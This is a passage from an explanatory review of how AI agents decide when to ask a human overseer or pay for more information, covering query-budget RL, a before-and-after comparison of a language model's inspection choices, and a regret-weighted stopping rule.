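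In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent asks when its performance drops or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. Each question reduces its reward, and the agent has a limited budget of questions and must wait between them. Like the CoinRun agent at the wall, it asks only after something has gone wrong, so the rule offers little protection against mistakes that can't be undone.

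### Language models that pay for information

Language models can reason in words about whether more information is worth its price. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with hidden rules. In one task, the model had to choose among 14 candidates and could pay to inspect each one first. Both versions found the best candidate, worth 93.29 points, within the first few inspections.

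| | Inspections | Total price | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14 | 134 | −40.71 |
| After training | 8 | 27 | 66.29 |

The untrained model wrote that it would check a few more candidates in case it was missing a better one, then inspected all the remaining ones. If its first eight inspections were the same as the trained model's, its last six must have used up about 107 points. To make up for that, one of the six candidates would have had to be worth more than 200 points. The trained model wrote that it would stop because only a dramatically better candidate would justify another inspection, and finding one seemed unlikely.

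In another task, training corrected the opposite mistake of committing too early. The untrained model stocked a shelf before it knew how the profits would develop, and then couldn't afford the item it wanted. The trained model first examined all eight items and then planned all seven periods. These two examples are only two pairs of runs, so they don't show how often either version buys too much information or commits too early.

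The trained model compared the price of another inspection with its likely benefit, but it never wrote down a prior over the remaining candidates or computed an expected gain. It called a better candidate "unlikely" without giving a probability. It learned to stop at a sensible point because training rewarded good net results, so this habit may not carry over to tasks where information is worth more or less than it was in training.

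*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) directly trains the stopping decision for language-model agents that acquire tools one at a time from a ranked list. At each step, let $\Delta$ be the payoff from stopping now minus the best payoff the agent could still reach by continuing. The agent should stop if $\Delta$ is zero or more. The paper proves that the agent's total regret on a task equals the sum of $|\Delta|$ over its wrong decisions.

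Suppose the payoffs with zero to four tools are 0, 3, 2, 6 and 5. An agent that stops at one tool makes one mistake and loses 3 points, because it could have reached 6. An agent that continues to four tools also makes one mistake, but loses only 1 point. A rule trained only to make as few mistakes as possible would treat the two as equally bad, so the method trains the stopping rule to put more weight on avoiding mistakes that lose more points. The agent needs no prior over what the next tool will do, but its designers need training tasks in which they know the payoff at every stage.

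Such payoffs are much harder to get when the agent is asking a person. An inspection returns a figure at a stated price, whereas an overseer's answer may be wrong, and the harm done by an interruption depends on what the overseer was doing. Designers can train an agent on their best guess of that harm, but the agent then learns a habit suited to the guess. If the overseer's time later becomes more valuable, a Bayesian agent can use the new value in its calculation and immediately ask less. Designers could tell a language model the new value in its instructions, since Hudson's models changed their behaviour when instructed to accept shutdown. They would still have to measure how much less it asked and whether it dropped the least important questions.
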